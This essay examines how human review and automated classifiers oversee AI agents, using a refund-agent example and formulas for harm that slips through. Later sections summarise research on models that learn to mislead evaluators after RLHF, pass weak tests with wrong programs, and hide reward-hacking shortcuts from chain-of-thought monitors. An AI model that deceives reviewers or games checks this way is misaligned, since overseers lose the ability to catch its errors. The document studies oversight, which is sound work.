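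Reviewers can also have the authority to override a system but not use it in practice. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system's recommendation turns out to have been right. In Durham, England, police used a program that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements and recommends that organisations treat a system as automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

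So review is most likely to work when a person with the right expertise and real authority judges a small number of cases, has time for each, and uses independent evidence to form an opinion before seeing the machine's. No study described here compared this full combination with ordinary review. Requiring these conditions would also rule out many current arrangements. For example, Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts.

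### Remedies

The most direct way to protect reviewers' independence is to ask them to decide before they see the AI's answer. The clerk would work out the refund from the order, enter €40, and only then see the draft that promises €240. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that such "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance on AI.

In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. The experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI's were right or wrong. Few of the errors they missed therefore seem to have spread to their own ratings.

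Forcing people to think does not always help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students, though the students were not reviewing AI output. Whether people decide before or after seeing the AI's answer may also matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. Deciding first also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

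A warning can direct reviewers' attention to the cases that need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. All the doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of those cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models.

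The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. Because the doctors received both cues together, the trial doesn't show which one helped. Such warnings also depend on the models that produce them, and a green light on a wrong recommendation might make a doctor less careful than no light would.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, if an AI suggests a refund and explains that "The customer returned the lamp, which cost €40", the clerk can quickly check the amount. A page of fluent reasoning about the shop's refund policy may only make a wrong amount look well reasoned.

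Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial is a reason to try this. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts alone would not fix that unless people who expect only three a day read each one more carefully than people starting a long series, which the trial did not test.

An agent can ask for approval less often if people approve a whole plan at once. Users often reject plans, which suggests that they engage with them, but no trial described here has measured how many faulty plans people catch. The plan may also differ from what the agent then does. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. The shop's manager could approve a sensible plan to "refund customers for the items they returned", and the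 agent could still promise €240 for the lamp.

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, measure the problem but don't fix it. An employer can respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. But one bad month is weak evidence that a clerk is tired, because the 20 wrong refunds in the earlier example are a small sample. The clerk who stops 60% of errors would usually catch 8 to 16 of them, and the one who stops 30% could easily catch 8 or 9.

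*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that planted errors can overstate how many natural errors a reviewer would catch. Planted errors may be more obvious than real ones, and EduPanel's experts caught large errors more often than small ones. Planting also makes errors more common, and people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. Copying the agent's actual mistakes and planting only a few at a time would give a more realistic figure.

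Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice doing the work without AI. They add that people who benefit when an output is approved should not review it. Their proposals are based on research into automation and attention, and they call for studies of how well these measures work with AI agents.

One field study suggests that better interface design can solve only part of the problem. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's conversations with students over three months. The tutors found the work repetitive. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made it more interesting, and they valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, because they rarely saw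 it affect the assistant or the students. The study examined the tutors' experience and did not measure how many errors they caught.

### When the reviewer is a classifier

Anthropic responded to weak human review by replacing most of it. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has an "Auto-review" mode. A statement that an agent's actions were "reviewed" may now mean that a model reviewed them.

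Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, but its developers still have to choose between missed dangers and needless interruptions. Anthropic built it in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of real actions in which the agent had gone too far, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second, slower stage rechecks everything the filter blocks. It cut false alarms to 0.4%, or about 40 interruptions per 10,000 harmless actions instead of 850, but raised misses to the 17% mentioned earlier.

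The classifier's 17% miss rate on real cases is also higher than its 11% miss rate in the trial with testers. The trial's commands were clearly dangerous, while the real cases often depended on what the user had agreed to. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The trial suggests that few people check that carefully, but it doesn't rule out that some do.

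Automated reviewers also have blind spots. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against a record of the consultation. The researchers measured how often a model scored a faulty note below a corrected version of the same note, where guessing would give 50%. One model did so 89% of the time when the note contained something false, but at most 56% of the time when the note left something out, such as an allergy, and so had no false text to flag.

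The model did better when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods caught only 37% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study also let omissions through, so replacing them with a model would not necessarily protect patients from omissions.

Combining different kinds of check can catch more errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote among several models caught 87% of the faults, and a program with fixed rules caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, because each caught some that the other missed. The shop could likewise have a simple program compare each promised refund with the price of the returned items, so that the clerk can concentrate on cases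 that need judgement.

Automated approval still leaves some decisions to people. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. Its classifier is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants one must leave auto mode or run the command personally. These decisions are harder than the routine ones that were automated, and the person making them may not have been following the work. Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in 1983. Operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are less prepared when they have to step in.

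## What do the two achieve together, and how can a claim be checked?

Preference training can reduce the number of harmful actions a model proposes, and human review can stop some of those that remain. Three numbers determine how many get through:

- p, the share of the model's proposed actions that are harmful
- c, the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer
- d, the detection rate, or the share of harmful actions shown to reviewers that they stop

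Out of N proposed actions, pN are harmful. Reviewers see c × pN of these and stop d × c × pN. The others take effect, so the rate of harm that gets through is:

p − pcd = p(1 − cd)

In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones and an automated classifier stopped 89%. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer sees every action. Over 250 working days, the agent would propose 25 harmful actions. At the trial's rates, about 22 would get past a reviewer as inattentive as the testers, and about three would get past the classifier.

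The share c is the fraction of harmful actions that reviewers see, not the fraction of all actions. In Appen's example of a platform that screens posts, reviewers saw 22% of the posts but 84% of the model's errors, so c was 0.84. Because the formula multiplies c by d, a reviewer who sees half the harmful actions and catches every one stops as many as a reviewer who sees them all and catches half.

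Halving p always halves the harm, but doubling a detection rate of 13.6% reduces it by only 16%. If reviewers stop 90% of harmful actions, however, a fall to 80% doubles the number that get through. A company with inattentive reviewers may therefore gain more from a better model than from slightly better review, while one with excellent reviewers needs to notice quickly if they become less careful.

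The formula counts every harm equally. It also assumes that a blocked action stays blocked, but an agent may try another way to reach the same result.

### Why the two safeguards affect each other

A developer could measure p in its tests, a customer could measure d among its staff, and someone could put both numbers into the formula. The result would be wrong if a new model also changed how easily reviewers notice errors. Suppose training cuts harmful actions to a third, but makes the remaining ones harder to spot:

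| Per million actions, all reviewed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed | 1,000 | 333 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 900 | 167 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 100 | 167 |

Harm rises from 0.10 to about 0.17 per 1,000 actions, even though the model proposes fewer harmful actions. The company would also see 81% fewer justified refusals, and could easily take the drop as further good news. With p at a third of its old value, harm rises whenever the detection rate falls below 70%.

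Detection rates can fall even if no error becomes more convincing. Suppose an agent writes 100 wrong emails, 50 with obvious errors and 50 with subtle ones. A clerk stops 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so 50 wrong emails reach customers. Training then removes 40 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The clerk works as before, but the overall detection rate falls from 50% to 23% because most of the remaining errors are subtle. The agent now writes 40% fewer wrong emails, but the number that reach customers falls only from 50 to 46.

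Training still helps in this case, though less than the developer's figures suggest. It can increase the harm only if it makes the errors themselves harder to detect.

### Can training make errors harder to detect?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

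The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and once with a general reward model trained on preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

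| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59% → 35% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70% → 52% |

The comparison includes only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so training did not lower detection by removing the easy errors. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the drop either. But the trained model produced more convincing fabricated evidence, more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. Its accuracy barely improved, so p fell too little to offset the drop in detection.

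A later attempt to build on this work found serious faults in it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, reports that the training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it could only favour arguments that sounded right. As a result, the model in training could rarely learn to answer correctly. The software also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems.

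Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training with the general reward model, using complete passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they brought back the shortened passages with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two kinds of training. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because people who evaluate answers in practice also lack the time to check everything.

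The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so training can lower the rate at which people catch errors. But we can't infer much from the size of that effect about ordinary RLHF, where a developer would try to give the model enough information to answer. The danger is greatest when the people or programs that judge answers cannot check them. The rater who compared two refund emails without an order to check them against was in much the same position as the reward model that lacked the passage.

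*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some support from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The experiment measured the model's language, so it does not establish how many more errors a reviewer would miss.

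Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a related effect, though not from preference training. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (earning a task's reward without properly doing the task) also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

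Someone who read only the model's reasoning could have found at most 89% of its shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them in the solutions, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). It warns that training against the shortcuts people observe may encourage shortcuts they are less likely to notice. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues more generally that if training rewards success and penalises only detected violations, more training can make a model better at evading detection.

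### Will better training make review unnecessary?

People who expect training to replace review can argue from the same formula. An unreviewed model that proposes one harmful action in a million does less harm than a model that proposes one in 1,000 and has a reviewer who stops 89% of them, because 110 harmful actions per million still get past the reviewer. Models are also improving. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

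Mitchell and colleagues doubt that anyone will build such dependable models. They also argue that tests before release cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take, and that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most companies can afford. They note that safety frameworks and regulations still require human oversight, although the EU AI Act's requirement for high-risk systems has not yet taken effect.

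A milder form of the objection is that preference training could improve oversight, because people can give low ratings to outputs that are hard to check. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people often prefer fluent, confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical, so training on such ratings could make errors harder to catch. This reply is strongest when raters judge only the final text, and weaker when a program or a well-informed expert can check whether the work is right.

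The value of review also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Checking an action is worth the cost if p × d × H is greater than k, where p is the probability that the action is wrong, d the share of errors the reviewer stops, H the cost of the harm and k the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs €0.50, the reviewer stops 60% of errors and a wrong refund costs the company €200. Review then pays for itself if more than about one refund in 240 is wrong. If a wrong bank transfer costs €200,000, the threshold falls to about one in 240,000. Better training could therefore make it sensible to stop reviewing small refunds long before large transfers.

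### Questions that separate the two

When a vendor says that a product uses "human feedback", a buyer can ask two questions about the people involved:

1. If they stopped work today, would the next output still go out?
2. If nobody could change the model's weights any more, would their decisions still matter?

The model would keep answering customers if the raters stopped work today, and further comparisons could not affect its answers if the developer froze the weights. By contrast, an email that needs a clerk's approval waits while the clerk is away, and the clerk can stop it by refusing, without any change to the model.

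| | The output waits if the people stop work | The output goes out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Their decisions matter with frozen weights** | A clerk who must approve each email | A clerk who can cancel an email within 30 minutes, or who checks sent emails |
| **Their decisions do not matter with frozen weights** | An employee who has to click "approve" and may not refuse | A rater who compares answers for training |

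Requiring an employee to click before an email goes out does not protect the customer if a manager forbids refusals. The employee in the lower left of the table is in this position and can only delay the email. The people in the upper right have real power, but they can prevent harm only if they act before the email goes out.

A system whose model weights stay fixed does not necessarily have human review. Experts whose written feedback changes an agent's instructions, as in Databricks' Agent Bricks, can influence the next output without being able to stop it. The buyer should therefore also ask who or what checked a particular output before it took effect, and whether that check could have blocked it. If a classifier did the checking, the vendor is offering an automated check rather than human review.

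The answers can differ within one product. An agent might wait for approval before it deletes a file but send messages without approval. A buyer should ask about each kind of action separately, since "a human is in the loop" could be true only of the deletions.

### What evidence to ask for

The answers reveal which safeguard a vendor offers, but not how well it works. The evidence depends on the claim:

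| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People's preferences shaped the model | Whether people, another model or a fixed rule made the comparisons, what instructions they followed, and which model version the developer trained on them |
| Training made the model safer | Results before and after the training, on tasks and tools like the buyer's, with the number of runs, the definition of a failure and any signs that the model recognised the test |
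| People review the outputs | The rule that selects outputs, proof that the software holds them, and a record of who decided what and when |
| Reviewers catch errors | The share of planted errors they stopped, and an independent check of outputs they approved |
| The product learns from corrections | What changed, when it changed, and the error rate before and after |

A long list of raters' choices supports only the first claim. A log of approvals supports the third but not the fourth. To estimate the harm that gets through, the buyer needs p from tests and c and d from actual review. The company should measure c and d again after every major change to the model, since a detection rate measured on the old model may not apply to the new one's errors.

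Mitchell and colleagues suggest some easier-to-check signs that review is getting worse. Reviewers may spend less time on each item while approving just as many, or spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. They may also stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. For agents, an auditor can compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions to see whether the reviewer approved an inaccurate summary. These signs are easy to manipulate once they become targets. For example, a clerk who must spend at least a minute on each email can leave it open while doing something else.

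### How much a clean record proves

A vendor may report that people reviewed 3,000 outputs and found no failures. How much this proves depends on their detection rate. If a share p of outputs is bad and reviewers notice a share d of the bad ones, the chance that they find nothing in n independent outputs is:

(1 − pd)ⁿ ≈ exp(−npd)

To get an upper limit for p at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the limit is:

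p < 3 / (nd)

| Detection rate | Upper limit on bad outputs after 3,000 with none found |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 89% | 1 in 890 |
| 60% | 1 in 600 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 136 |
| 0% | No limit |

If the reviewers miss nothing, their clean record suggests a failure rate below one in 1,000. If they are no better at catching failures than Anthropic's testers, the rate could be more than seven times as high. To support the original claim, they would then need to review about 22,000 outputs without finding a failure.

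Companies rarely know the detection rate exactly. If a clerk stopped 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. A cautious buyer would use 36%, which raises the limit from one in 600 to about one in 360. The calculation also requires a random sample of the outputs that the claim covers, because 3,000 easy cases reveal little about difficult ones.

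The same arithmetic makes it hard to justify ending review because a model is extremely reliable. To support a failure rate below one in a million, reviewers would have to check about three million outputs and find no failures, without having missed any. A company therefore needs either a great deal of checking or some other argument about the model before it can stop reviewing routine outputs.

### The refund agent

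Suppose the supplier of the furniture shop's agent advertises that it "combines continuous human feedback with a human in the loop". Every refund email would still go out if the supplier's raters stopped work, but without the shop's clerk, emails promising more than €100 would wait and the rest would go out unread. With the weights frozen, the raters could no longer influence any email. The shop's own clerk could still stop the one promising €240 for the lamp, and is therefore the only human in the loop who can protect that customer.

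The shop sends 2,000 refund emails a month, of which 20 are wrong. Suppose 12 of those promise more than €100, so c is 0.6, and the clerk stops 60% of the wrong emails that the rule selects. The formula gives:

20 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 12.8

About 13 customers a month receive a wrong email. If the clerk reviewed all 2,000 emails with the same detection rate, the number would fall to eight. But if the extra work made the clerk less attentive and the detection rate fell to 30%, the number would rise to 14, and the shop would pay for much more review and get a slightly worse result. Before making the change, the shop could try the heavier workload for a week, with planted errors to measure the detection rate.

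Now suppose the supplier releases a model that makes half as many mistakes, mostly smaller ones. Of the ten wrong emails a month, only three promise more than €100, so c falls to 0.3. About eight wrong emails get through instead of 13. Harm falls by 36% rather than by half because the shop's rule now misses a larger share of the errors. Lowering the review threshold or adding an automatic price check would address those errors more directly than further training on raters' preference for polite emails.

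The shop could then replace the supplier's slogan with a claim that a customer or regulator can check: "A clerk must approve every email about a refund over €100 before we send it. In our latest test, the clerk stopped 12 of 20 planted errors. We do not review emails about smaller refunds before sending them." If the shop also cites the model's error rate, it should state which version was tested, when, and on what kinds of refund, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.
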